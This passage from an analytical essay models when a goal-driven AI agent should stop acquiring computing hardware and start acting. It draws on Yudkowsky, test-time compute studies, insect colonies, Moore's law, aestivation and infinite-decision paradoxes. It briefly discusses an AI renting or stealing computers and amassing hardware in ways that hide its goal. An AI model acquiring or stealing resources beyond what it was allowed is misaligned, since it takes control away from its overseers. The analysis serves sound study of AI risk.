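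The argument for less is that many search problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests work w in improving itself would then gain only log(w), and reinvesting the gain would raise that gain to log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is to base 10, the first gain is 3, reinvestment raises it to 3.0013, and further rounds add practically nothing.

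Yudkowsky's main evidence against this picture is human evolution. If every improvement to the hominid brain had been ten times as hard to find as the one before, each should have taken evolution about ten times as long, and he sees no sign of that in the fossil record. He also applies the reasoning of the resource balance principle to the body's energy, about 20% of which goes to the brain. Suppose a mutation had allowed the same thinking for 19%. If more thinking was no longer useful, evolution would have kept the saving and the brain would have shrunk. But our ancestors' brains grew, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. More efficient lighting, for example, can lead people to spend more on lighting.

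This is decent evidence against returns that collapse almost at once, but much weaker evidence about what happens beyond the human range. Yudkowsky concedes that the most impressive gains all come from one species, and that some of them, such as language, may have been available only once. Brain size and brain design also changed together, so he can't say how much extra size alone would have achieved. And hominids used their brains partly to outwit each other, which would be of little use to a singleton.

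Even if Yudkowsky is right about the returns, an AI might have little reason to build computers. He expects better algorithms to matter more than added hardware, and he expects an AI that wants more hardware to rent or steal existing machines because that is faster than waiting for new chip factories. With constant reinvestment, an investment that grows by 0.1% an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that grows a hundredfold in the same time. He adds that improvements to code will eventually run out, and building computers could then become the best investment left.

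### What longer thinking has bought so far

Users of many language models can choose how long the model reasons before it answers, so some of the returns to longer reasoning can be measured directly. Wei et al. (2026), in *Exstill*, report that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 lifted its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. At the higher setting, the model made 28% fewer errors and produced about 2.5 times as much text.

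*GIM* (2026) compared thinking levels across many models on tasks that combine several mental skills. Several models gained 0.6 to 0.9 logits between the low and high settings. On the simplest such scale, a model that solved a question half the time at the low setting would solve it 65% to 71% of the time at the high one. GPT-5.4 Pro, near the top of the ranking, gained only 0.012 logits beyond the high setting, too little to distinguish from zero.

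*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found the same leveling off across 19 open models. Accuracy rose quickly each time computing power was multiplied, then stopped rising. Harder tests took more computing power to reach that point. Some of the leveling off is built into the tests, since scores can't exceed 100%. The ceiling applies to benchmark questions because they are decisions with fixed options, so the results don't rule out larger returns on open-ended work.

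Thinking for longer sometimes makes answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it a few worked examples largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out such failures, and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests.

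Models also reason for too long on ordinary benchmarks. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) interrupted six models at regular intervals in their reasoning to ask for an answer. All six continued well past their peak accuracy and had lost between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points by the end. Most of the later steps left the answer unchanged, but a growing share of the changes were harmful. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) likewise found that long reasoning is associated with models abandoning correct answers.

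Other results need more caution. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 got 93% of mathematics problems right when its reasoning was of modest length, but only 44% in the longest tenth of cases. Models also tend to write more when they are struggling with a problem, so this doesn't show that the length caused the errors. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy barely varied with length. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) shows that models would do much better if they stopped as soon as they reached the right answer, but stopping them at that moment requires already knowing the answer.

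More computing power would never harm an ideal agent, because it can ignore a misleading result. These models evidently don't always do that, so more computing power can have negative value for them until they learn when to stop. In that case, improving the stopping rule would be a better investment than buying a bigger computer.

### Getting more from the same experiments

We can learn little from benchmark questions about research, where much of the computing power goes into experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. On eight open-ended tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate coding agent ran them, with a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

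A model's score is the chip time the experts needed to reach a given result divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so an agent that chose experiments as well as the experts would gain about as much from matching Opus 5.5's judgment as from having 2.3 times as many hours on the same chip. The older model o1 scored 0.07. It used all 40 hours to get a result that the experts had reached in about three, so it wasted most of its chip time.

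The best models' score for this kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas, which could lift an agent above the ceiling for a fixed set of options. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either. Most of the better submissions combined or adapted known methods. The tasks also came with a quick, reliable way to score progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed it from four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

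An agent can also save chip time by predicting an experiment's result instead of running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the outcomes of 1,173 experiments. The simplest method, guessing that the next score will equal the last one, had an average error of 0.608 on their scale. Random variation between repeated runs makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two figures, so for now an agent has to run many of its experiments.

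They also tested whether more thinking could substitute for more chip time. Making Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient but raised the total cost by 53%. Running the original version for 38% longer should have had a similar effect and would have raised the cost by only about 38%. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as the longer-thinking version of Opus 5.0, which cost 42% more to run than Opus 5.5. The measurements are rough (the interval for the 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18), but if they are about right, the resource balance principle implies that this agent should get better software first, then more chip time, and pay for extra thinking only if it can get neither.

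## When to stop building and start acting

The resource balance principle describes how to divide a budget at a single moment. But a computer bought this year can help pay for two more next year, and while it does so it isn't working on the goal. An agent therefore has to choose when to switch its hardware from funding more computers to working on the goal.

### The rule for a fixed deadline

Suppose the agent starts with an amount K₀ of hardware. While it reinvests everything, its stock has a *growth rate* of g per year. If it instead puts a stock K to work on its goal, it gets aK units of what it values per year. At time T everything ends, and leftover hardware is worth nothing. The agent that calculates decimals of pi fits this description well, since it can either rent out its computers and buy more with the proceeds or use them to calculate digits.

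If hardware doubles every year, g = 0.693. With three years left, a machine that spends a day on the goal produces one machine-day of digits. If it spends that day building, it adds 0.693/365 of a new machine, which can calculate for the remaining 1,095 days. That yields 2.08 machine-days, so building is better. With one year left, a day of building yields only 0.69 machine-days, so acting is better.

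In general, a short time dt spent acting yields a·dt per machine. The same time spent building yields g·dt new machines, and each can act for the remaining T − t years, which makes g·dt × a(T − t) in total. Building is better when

g(T − t) > 1

or in other words when more than 1/g years remain. The new machines could also spend some of their time building, which only strengthens the case for building early on. Neither a nor K appears in the condition, so every machine faces the same choice and the agent gains nothing by splitting its hardware between the two jobs. It should do nothing but build until 1/g years before the deadline, and after that it should only act.

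Calculus gives the same answer. If the agent switches at time t, it produces aK₀e^(gt) × (T − t) in total, which is highest when T − t = 1/g.

If computing power doubles every year and the agent has ten years, it builds for 8.56 years and acts for 1.44. Its computing power grows 377-fold before it switches, and by the end it has produced about 543 times what its original hardware could produce in a year. If it had acted from the first day, it would have produced only 10 times that one-year output. Because it produces nothing but more computers for over eight years, an observer might well conclude that acquiring them was its only goal.

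Switching too late is worse than switching too early. This agent loses 15% of its total if it switches a year early, 39% if it switches a year late, and all of it if it switches a year and a half late.

When growth is slow or the deadline is near, the building phase disappears. If gT is 1 or less, the agent has at most 1/g years from the start, so it should act immediately. The advantage of building also shrinks quickly before it reaches that point, as these figures for a ten-year deadline show:

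| Hardware doubles every | Build for | Act for | Total, compared with acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.3 years | 0.7 years | about 27,800 times |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 1.4 years | 54 times |
| 2 years | 7.1 years | 2.9 years | 3.4 times |
| 3 years | 5.7 years | 4.3 years | 1.6 times |
| 7 years | none | 10 years | the same |

All of this assumes the agent has a deadline. Without one, the condition for building always holds. A risk that somebody will stop the agent partway also changes the calculation.

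### Buying one machine at a time

Many goals have a definite size, and the agent wants to reach them soon. Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018) studied this version of the problem in *Cookie Clicker*, using an online game. The player bakes cookies and can spend them on items that bake more cookies per second. In the main version, the player aims to own M cookies as soon as possible.

The best strategy in the game Cookie Clicker provably always has two phases. In the buying phase, the player buys each item as soon as they can afford it, because an item bought later has less time to bake cookies. In the waiting phase, the player buys nothing and lets the cookies pile up.

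The stopping rule comes from comparing two times. Suppose the player makes G cookies per second, has just spent the last of them, and could next buy an item that costs y and adds x cookies per second. Waiting for M cookies takes M/G seconds. Buying the item first takes y/G seconds of saving and then M/(G + x) seconds of waiting. The second plan is at least as fast when

M/(G + x) ≥ y/x

A player who spends everything on such items grows at a rate of x/y, so y/x is 1/g. The player should buy another item only if reaching the goal would still take at least 1/g even with it. This is the earlier rule, with the time left to reach the goal in place of the time left until the deadline.

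Suppose the player starts at one cookie per second and needs 1,000, and each item costs 10 and adds one per second. A player who buys 99 items and then waits finishes in 62 seconds, compared with 1,000 seconds for a player who buys nothing. With more purchases, reaching 10,000 would take only 85 seconds. But in the real game, an item's price rises by 15% after every purchase, so the player should stop after 14 items, even though there are many more to buy. Reaching 1,000 then takes 127 seconds, more than half of which is waiting.

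Choosing between different items is harder. Demaine and colleagues give each item a score of y/x + y/G, and if the player is going to buy two items in a row, the one with the lower score should come first. The term y/G is the time it takes to save up for the item, which matters most when income is low, so a player should start with cheap items and move on to expensive ones that offer better value. If income arrives in installments, finding the exact best order is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that Conitzer and Sandholm found in metareasoning. But in the main version of the problem, a simple rule based on the score gets closer and closer to the best possible time as the target grows.

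They also consider a player who wants to reach a certain *rate* of baking. That player never enters a waiting phase, and neither would an agent that valued hardware for its own sake.

### When insects switch

Bumblebees and many wasps face the same problem every summer. A colony can raise workers, which gather food and help it grow, or new queens and males, the only members that pass on its genes to the next year. Workers correspond to the agent's hardware, and winter to its deadline. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) describes the standard model, which Macevicz and Oster published in 1976. In this model, the best schedule is again all-or-nothing, with only workers at first and then only queens and males.

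A thesis on the same problem, *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, finds that the best time to switch is about one generation before the season ends. It applies the model to the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* and the hornet *Vespa orientalis*, whose colonies do switch suddenly.

Many other species don't switch suddenly from raising workers to raising reproductives. In the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, for example, colonies near Würzburg in Germany raise both side by side for a period. Biologists have usually explained this as a way of spreading risk, because a colony can't know when the season will end. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* tested this explanation by letting the season's length vary in its model. When the length was less certain, the best time to switch came earlier, but the switch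 stayed sudden unless the variation was extreme. At Würzburg, the season's length probably varies by no more than about 10%, which is too little to explain a gradual change.

An artificial agent might respond to an uncertain deadline in the opposite way, by building for longer. The insect model maximizes the geometric mean of a colony's success over many years, because a single year without offspring ends the line. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility is its total output can accept a chance of producing nothing if its average output is high enough. Suppose that hardware doubles every year and the deadline will fall after either 8 or 12 years, with equal probability. An agent that maximizes the geometric mean should stop building after 7.15 years, while one that maximizes expected output should continue for 10.56 years. The second agent has a 50% chance of missing the deadline and producing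 nothing, but its average output is 1,087 times what the starting hardware could produce in a year. No plan that starts acting by year 8 averages more than 512 times that amount.

### Falling returns

The thesis also has a better explanation for gradual switching, which is falling returns. If each additional unit of resources achieves less than the one before, raising workers and reproductives at the same time can be best. *Sex-allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* likewise links the sudden switch to productivity that rises in proportion to the colony's size. It also shows that conflict between the queen and her workers over which offspring to raise changes the time of the switch but doesn't make it gradual.

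Falling returns to acting greatly change the result for a computing agent. Suppose that four times as much hardware only doubles what the agent achieves per year, while its hardware can still double every year and the deadline is still ten years away. The first machine it assigns to the goal is now much more useful than the thousandth, so it should assign a few from the beginning. The best plan starts with about 0.1% of the hardware on the goal. The share rises to a seventh after 6.56 years and a third after 7.56, and from 8.56 years onward the agent only acts. In total, it achieves 40 times what its starting hardware could achieve in a year. Switching all the hardware from building to acting at the best single moment would give 34 times, and acting at once would give 10 times. The best plan therefore achieves four times as much as acting at once, compared with 54 times as much when returns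 don't fall.

Most uses of hardware that improve decisions have returns that fall this way or more steeply, because they can't be worth more than perfect information. The figure of 543 applies to agents like the pi calculator.

Returns to building can fall as well. Suppose the agent can add only a fixed amount of hardware each year, equal to what it started with, perhaps because it depends on a single chip factory. Its growth rate starts at 100%, drops to 50% once its stock has doubled, and keeps falling. The rule still works if g is the agent's growth rate at that moment. With ten years available, the agent should stop building after 4.5 years, when its stock is 5.5 times the original. Its total output is then about 30 times what its original stock could produce in a year.

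### Start-up time, impatience and doing both at once

A building program may need preparation before it produces anything. If preparation ties up all the agent's hardware for a year before growth begins, the best total halves from 543 to 272. Each further year halves it again. If preparation takes 5.8 years, building gives no more than acting at once. The agent should therefore either build on a large scale or not start, because a small program would need the same preparation and gain little from it.

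Impatience has surprisingly little effect at first. Suppose that results lose value at a rate r per year, so that a digit of pi next year is worth less than one today. The final acting phase then lasts

−ln(1 − r/g)/r years

If computing power doubles every year and results lose value at a rate of r = 10% a year, the agent should stop building 1.56 years before the deadline instead of 1.44. Even at 50%, the figure is only 2.56 years. But when results lose value as fast as hardware grows, the agent should act at once, however distant the deadline. The agent that has to deliver something by Friday should therefore start immediately if the result loses half its value each day it is late, because no data center doubles its computing power in a day.

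The same formula applies to hardware that wears out, where r is the rate at which machines fail and g is the rate at which working machines produce new ones. It can also be tried on the bees at Würzburg, where each worker can raise about 0.15 offspring per day and about 5% of workers die daily. For these rates, the formula gives a switch roughly eight days before the end of a season of 50 foraging days.

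So far, we have assumed that hardware working on the goal adds nothing to growth. But an AI company's chips might earn money by providing what customers want, which is also the company's goal, and the company can spend that money on more chips. If hardware that is acting still grows half as fast as hardware that is only building, the agent should begin to act two years before the deadline, and its total rises to 739 times the first year's output. If acting doesn't slow growth at all, the agent should act from the first day. Building and acting conflict most when nobody else will pay for the goal, as with making more paperclips than people want to buy.

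### Waiting for better machines

An agent can also get more computing power by waiting, if other people are improving computers. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when it is better to postpone buying a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

If computers double in speed every 18 months, a calculation that would take N months on a computer bought today would take N × 2^(−s/18) months on one bought s months from now. The total time, s + N × 2^(−s/18), is lowest when the remaining calculation takes 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Any job that would take less time than that on today's computer should start at once. For a job of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a computer and finish 26 months later, about three months sooner than by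 starting immediately.

The 1/g rule applies here too, with g now the rate at which the market improves. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, only jobs longer than about 2.5 years are worth postponing. But the improvement comes in bursts. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The expected arrival of the next generation of chips is therefore a better guide for a buyer than the average rate.

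Epoch AI's *The longest training run* covers the reverse case, in which a developer must finish training an AI model by a certain date and has to decide when to start. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them, and the best length for the run is again 1/g. With hardware improving at 0.281 a year, that is 3.55 years. Epoch AI's 2025 update also counted progress in algorithms, which reduced the figure to 8.6 months. The update notes that a developer can probably add new chips during a run. An agent that can do this doesn't need to choose one date for everything, because it can start with the machines it has and postpone only some of the purchases.

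The same reasoning applies to starships. *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) describes an "incentive trap" in which nobody sets out for a distant star because faster ships launched later would overtake them. For a given rate of progress, though, a certain departure date gives the earliest arrival.

An agent that follows Gottbrath and colleagues keeps its money and buys no new computer for a while, which looks like the opposite of acquiring hardware without end. But waiting works only if someone else is improving the hardware. A singleton that controls the chip industry can't just wait, because chips will then improve only if it assigns resources to improving them. Moore's law is also an extrapolation that will fail at some point, as *Simulations* (2012) warns in its own version of this calculation.

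### Waiting for a colder universe

The longest wait anyone has seriously proposed is more than a trillion years. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) start from Landauer's limit, which says that the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to temperature. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The background radiation in space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. The radiation will cool as the universe expands, levelling off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees after about 1.4 trillion years. A unit of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

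So a civilization that wants as much computation as possible should gather resources quickly and then "aestivate", which means to sleep through a hot summer. Sandberg and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason we see no aliens. They estimate that the Earth's mass-energy alone could power more computation in the cold era than the whole observable universe could now.

The timing resembles that of the model with a deadline. Since the yield grows exponentially while the universe cools, most of the benefit comes near the end, and a civilization that starts early wastes energy. Waiting is useful only until the universe stops cooling, and it might stop being useful sooner, after about 270 billion years, when the temperature falls so low that further cooling no longer reduces errors.

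Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument is wrong about which resource is scarce. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of other things that can still absorb disorder. For instance, a civilization with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine between them and use the power to erase bits until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase this way depends only on how far the objects are from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of outer space, so waiting gains nothing.

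Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would help once a civilization had used up all such differences in the matter it controlled. In their model, a greedy civilization that exploits each small drop in the background temperature gains almost nothing from the later cooling, while a patient one gains more the lower the final temperature is. Even then, a civilization could avoid waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in a large container and using it as another place to put disorder, but this requires more matter. They conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait until it controls and has fully exploited all the matter it can reach, and that the cooling gives it another reason to take control of that matter.

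The reply seems right about the physics. Its model reproduces the original result only when disorder has nowhere to go but the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues leave out some features of the real universe, such as the thinning of the radiation, which could affect both sides. In both papers, a civilization should gather resources early, but the papers differ on what it does with them afterwards. If Bennett and colleagues are right, it can compute as it goes along and doesn't need to sit idle for a trillion years. But it can't use the same energy to compute and to reach new galaxies, so it still has to decide when to stop expanding.

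### How long building takes

The world's stock of AI chips has recently more than doubled each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. An agent whose hardware grew at either rate would stop building about a year before its deadline.

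However, these figures are a poor guide to what an agent could achieve by reinvesting its own output. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI notes that it takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Some of those profits come from businesses that existed long before the current chips, and investors provide additional money. The model's growth rate counts only what the hardware itself earns, so it could be much lower.

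Lead times reduce growth further. In the model, new hardware starts work as soon as the agent pays for it, whereas real data centers take years to build. If everything arrives d years after the agent orders it, an order is worth placing only when more than d + 1/g years remain. Growth slows because hardware on order can't help pay for more. With a lead time of two years, hardware that would have doubled every year settles into doubling every two years. The agent should then place its last order 6.56 years into the ten, and its best total drops from 543 times the first year's output to about 33 times.

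Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates lead times for different kinds of investment. The last column of the table below adds the 1.44 years that an agent whose computing power doubles every year needs to make an investment worthwhile.

| Investment | Lead time | Time that must remain before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | almost none | 1.4 years |
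| Buying chips | about 0.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years | 2.4–3.4 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years | 3.4–4.4 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years | 3.4 years |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years | 5.4–6.4 years |

The times for chip factories are too short, since the chips still need a data center to go into, but the order of the cutoffs is informative. An agent with a ten-year deadline should stop starting chip factories around the fourth year and data centers around the seventh, and keep buying chips until the eighth. Someone who saw it cancel its factories might think it had lost interest in hardware, when it was only planning around its deadline.

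Construction times vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the large American sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, about as much as a million homes use. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus site in 122 days. Supplying the electricity can take much longer. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts a typical solar, wind or battery project at about five years and a transmission line at about a decade, and reports that the utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data center connections. Meanwhile, Meta was housing chips in tents in the same state. An agent with ten years left would gain nothing from starting a transmission line that took ten years to build.

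Lead times may also lengthen as projects get bigger. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI guessed that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. If so, g falls as the agent grows, and it should start acting sooner than it would if its early growth rate held. So far, Epoch AI has found only weak evidence of a slowdown since 2024, a period in which the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Robots and automated design might also shorten construction times, although nobody knows by how much.

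The lead times support Yudkowsky's guess that an AI in a hurry would rent or steal computers before it built any. Renting is nearly immediate, but Epoch AI's estimate covers only about $30 million worth of computing power, beyond which an agent has to buy. With a deadline two years away, even buying is barely worthwhile. An agent with yearly doubling would have about three weeks to place its orders, and then it should act with what it has.

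## Cases in which waiting always looks better

Now take the deadline away. Once the agent switches to its goal, it can work on it forever, but results again lose value at a rate of r per year, the *discount rate*. If the agent builds until time t and then only acts, its total output is worth

V(t) = aK₀e^((g − r)t) / r

The stock of computing power grows as it did in the model with a deadline. At a discount rate of r per year, an endless steady stream of output is worth 1/r years of output, and waiting t years to start it multiplies that value by e^(−rt).

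V rises with every year of waiting if g is larger than r and falls if g is smaller, in which case the agent should act at once. If hardware doubles every year and r is 10%, acting immediately is worth 10 times what the starting hardware can produce in a year. Waiting one year raises this to 18 times, and waiting ten years raises it to about 3,770 times. Because waiting another year always looks worthwhile, there is no best time to switch, but an agent that always waits produces nothing.

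With a deadline and these same rates, the agent keeps acquiring computing power until 1.56 years before the deadline, whether that is ten years away or ten thousand. The later the deadline, the closer the best plan comes to never acting, which is the worst plan.

### A wine that never stops improving

The philosopher John Pollock posed this problem in 1983 with a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Whichever evening the owner picks to drink it, a later one would have been better, but if she keeps waiting she never tastes it. She can't follow the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility, because no such option exists.

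The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) has a version closer to the agent with the computers. The agent can produce one unit of value now, and nothing afterwards, or postpone. If it postpones, it can produce two units or postpone again, and so on. An agent that always takes the better option postpones every time and produces nothing.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as a discontinuity at infinity. Plausible principles support each choice in an endless sequence, but the sequence converges on a choice worth far less than the values along the way would suggest. In the hardware model, V grows without limit as the agent switches later, but is zero if the agent never switches.

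### Sensible choices that add up to ruin

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine Donald Trump arriving in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, and Trump accepts. The next evening God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and Trump accepts again. The same happens every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell.

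They argue that his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. It is easy to make the same mistake with the formula for V. The formula gives the value of switching at time t, but an agent that will postpone again at t will never get that value.

Even an agent that correctly predicts its own behavior has no plan that it would be willing to carry out. Suppose it expects to act in year 50. Acting then makes sense only if it would not act in any later year, because acting later is worth more. But if it reached year 51 expecting never to act afterwards, it would act then, because acting is worth more than never acting. So in year 50 it should wait another year. The same reasoning rules out every other date. The agent can't plan never to act either, because if it foresaw that, it would act immediately.

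Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a puzzle in which the victim does think about her other choices. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. Satan points out that she should take the first piece whatever else she does. If she takes finitely many others, one more is harmless, and if she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and is better off with the extra piece. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all.

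If Eve has to choose the whole set of pieces at once, Satan's argument fails, because with infinitely many choices, taking the best option for each piece need not produce a good overall selection. Eve still has no best selection, because she could always add a piece. If she chooses one piece at a time and believes that her present choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. They don't see this as a fault in decision theory, because they think she suffers from being unable to bind herself to a plan, which they don't consider a failure of rationality.

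Meacham (2010) disagrees. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, he argues that excusing a decision rule whenever binding would have prevented the disaster has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and he suggests that we should reject the excuse.

Omohundro defended expected-utility maximization with the example of a driver who burns fuel going round in circles. But *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* notes that agents like Eve can also lose resources for nothing, even though their preferences have no obvious defect. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that arguments from exploitation have no force when there are infinitely many choices. This seems right to the extent that exploitation in such cases can't count against other agents without also counting against the maximizer. An argument that a rational agent must maximize expected utility therefore gives little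 guidance about an agent that can postpone acting forever.

### Trusting a successor to act

An agent can also postpone forever when a best option is available. Yudkowsky described this problem, the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 technical report. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents a version in which an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later.

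Suppose an agent's goal is to get a button pressed. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that waiting doesn't endanger the goal, so it does nothing. Its later self reasons the same way, and the button stays unpressed.

Unlike the owner of the wine, this agent has a best option, since pressing the button now would achieve its goal completely. It waits because it trusts itself too much and so reaches a false conclusion. Fallenstein and Soares formalize this mistake with an agent that departs from a default action only when it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To rely on a successor that uses the same logical system, the agent needs an axiom stating that whatever the system proves is true. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a system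 with such an axiom about itself is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is fine to wait.

Removing the axiom makes the agent press the button, but it also prevents the agent from approving obviously safe changes to its own program. The agent can't even justify keeping the program as it is. Fallenstein and Soares report almost the same paradox in one system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

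There are two partial repairs. In one, each version of the agent trusts only successors with weaker logical systems, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. The other uses an endless series of systems. Each proves only true statements and trusts the next about claims that a computer could check up to any given date. "The AI has not destroyed the world by year 100" is such a claim, but "somebody will eventually press the button" is not, because no amount of waiting without a press would refute it.

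Discounting makes the second repair more useful. If utility at each moment has an upper limit and the discount factors have a finite sum, everything after a sufficiently distant date matters very little, and the agent can compare its options using claims it can check. The agent whose output keeps growing faster than r doesn't meet these conditions.

*Vingean Reflection* reports that a self-trusting design called Marcello's Waterfall puts off its goal forever, while a modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, does not. An agent that builds ever more capable successors has a stronger apparent reason to wait than the agent in the button case, because leaving the goal to a successor with more hardware seems better than acting now, not just harmless.

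### Ways to stop waiting

Perhaps the most direct remedy is for the agent to bind itself to a date. It could program all its machines to switch to the goal in year 50 and make the program impossible to change. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that there is no best date, but any date is better than never acting. In Eve's case, the binding has to be very reliable. If she has even one chance in ten million of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. A similar chance of error would help the agent with the computers, because one accidental decision to act would end its waiting.

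The agent could leave the date to chance, for example by rolling a die each year and acting when it rolls a six. It will act with probability one, after six rolls on average. Its expected utility is still infinite at the rates used above, because the value of acting rises by 81% each year while the chance of still waiting falls by only a sixth. But when a six comes up, acting is worth a finite amount and continuing to roll has infinite expected utility, so a maximizer that hasn't bound itself to the plan would ignore the six.

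Settling for "good enough" has a similar weakness. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if producing n units is satisfactory, then postponing is satisfactory too, since even more will be available later. An agent that judges each choice separately can therefore settle for good enough and still wait forever. It does better to judge whole strategies, because never acting produces nothing and so isn't good enough. But if the agent plans to act in year 50, a new plan to act in year 60 would also be good enough when that year arrives, so the agent has to be unwilling to reconsider.

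Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that agents planning in the real world usually have no optimal plan. An office robot may do better to deliver a document to office 1 than to office 2. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging its battery may be better than just delivering it to office 1, and the robot can keep adding useful steps to either plan. It would be absurd for the robot to adopt no plan for this reason. Pollock proposes that it evaluate a new plan by how much it changes the combined value of everything the robot plans to do. This rule would lead the agent acquiring computers to set a date to act, because any date is better than none. But it wouldn't stop the agent from repeatedly postponing that date, since each postponement is also an improvement.

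The standard remedy in decision theory is to put an upper limit on utilities, which Arntzenius and colleagues would rather avoid. They describe a man called Methuselah who would prefer any chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar if the number of extra years were large enough. His preferences seem coherent, but only unbounded utilities can represent them.

A limit on utility doesn't guarantee a best date to stop acquiring computing power and act, because an unlimited supply of options can still leave no best choice. In *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a being called Omega asks for any positive number x and pays 1 − x units of utility. Utility can't exceed 1, but half of any number you name would have paid more.

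The limit does ensure that some switching date is nearly as good as any other. Let X be the agent's discounted total, measured in years of output from its starting hardware, and let the agent's utility be X/(X + 1,000). Its utility is 0.79 if it switches after ten years and 0.9993 if it switches after twenty. Waiting longer than that can add at most 0.0007.

A constant risk of losing everything acts like a higher discount rate. If h is the hazard rate while the agent builds, V(t) becomes proportional to e^((g − r − h)t). With yearly doubling and a 10% discount rate, waiting still looks better unless h exceeds 0.593, or about a 45% chance of losing everything each year. If h is 0.2, waiting 50 years multiplies expected utility by about 340 million, although the agent has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long.

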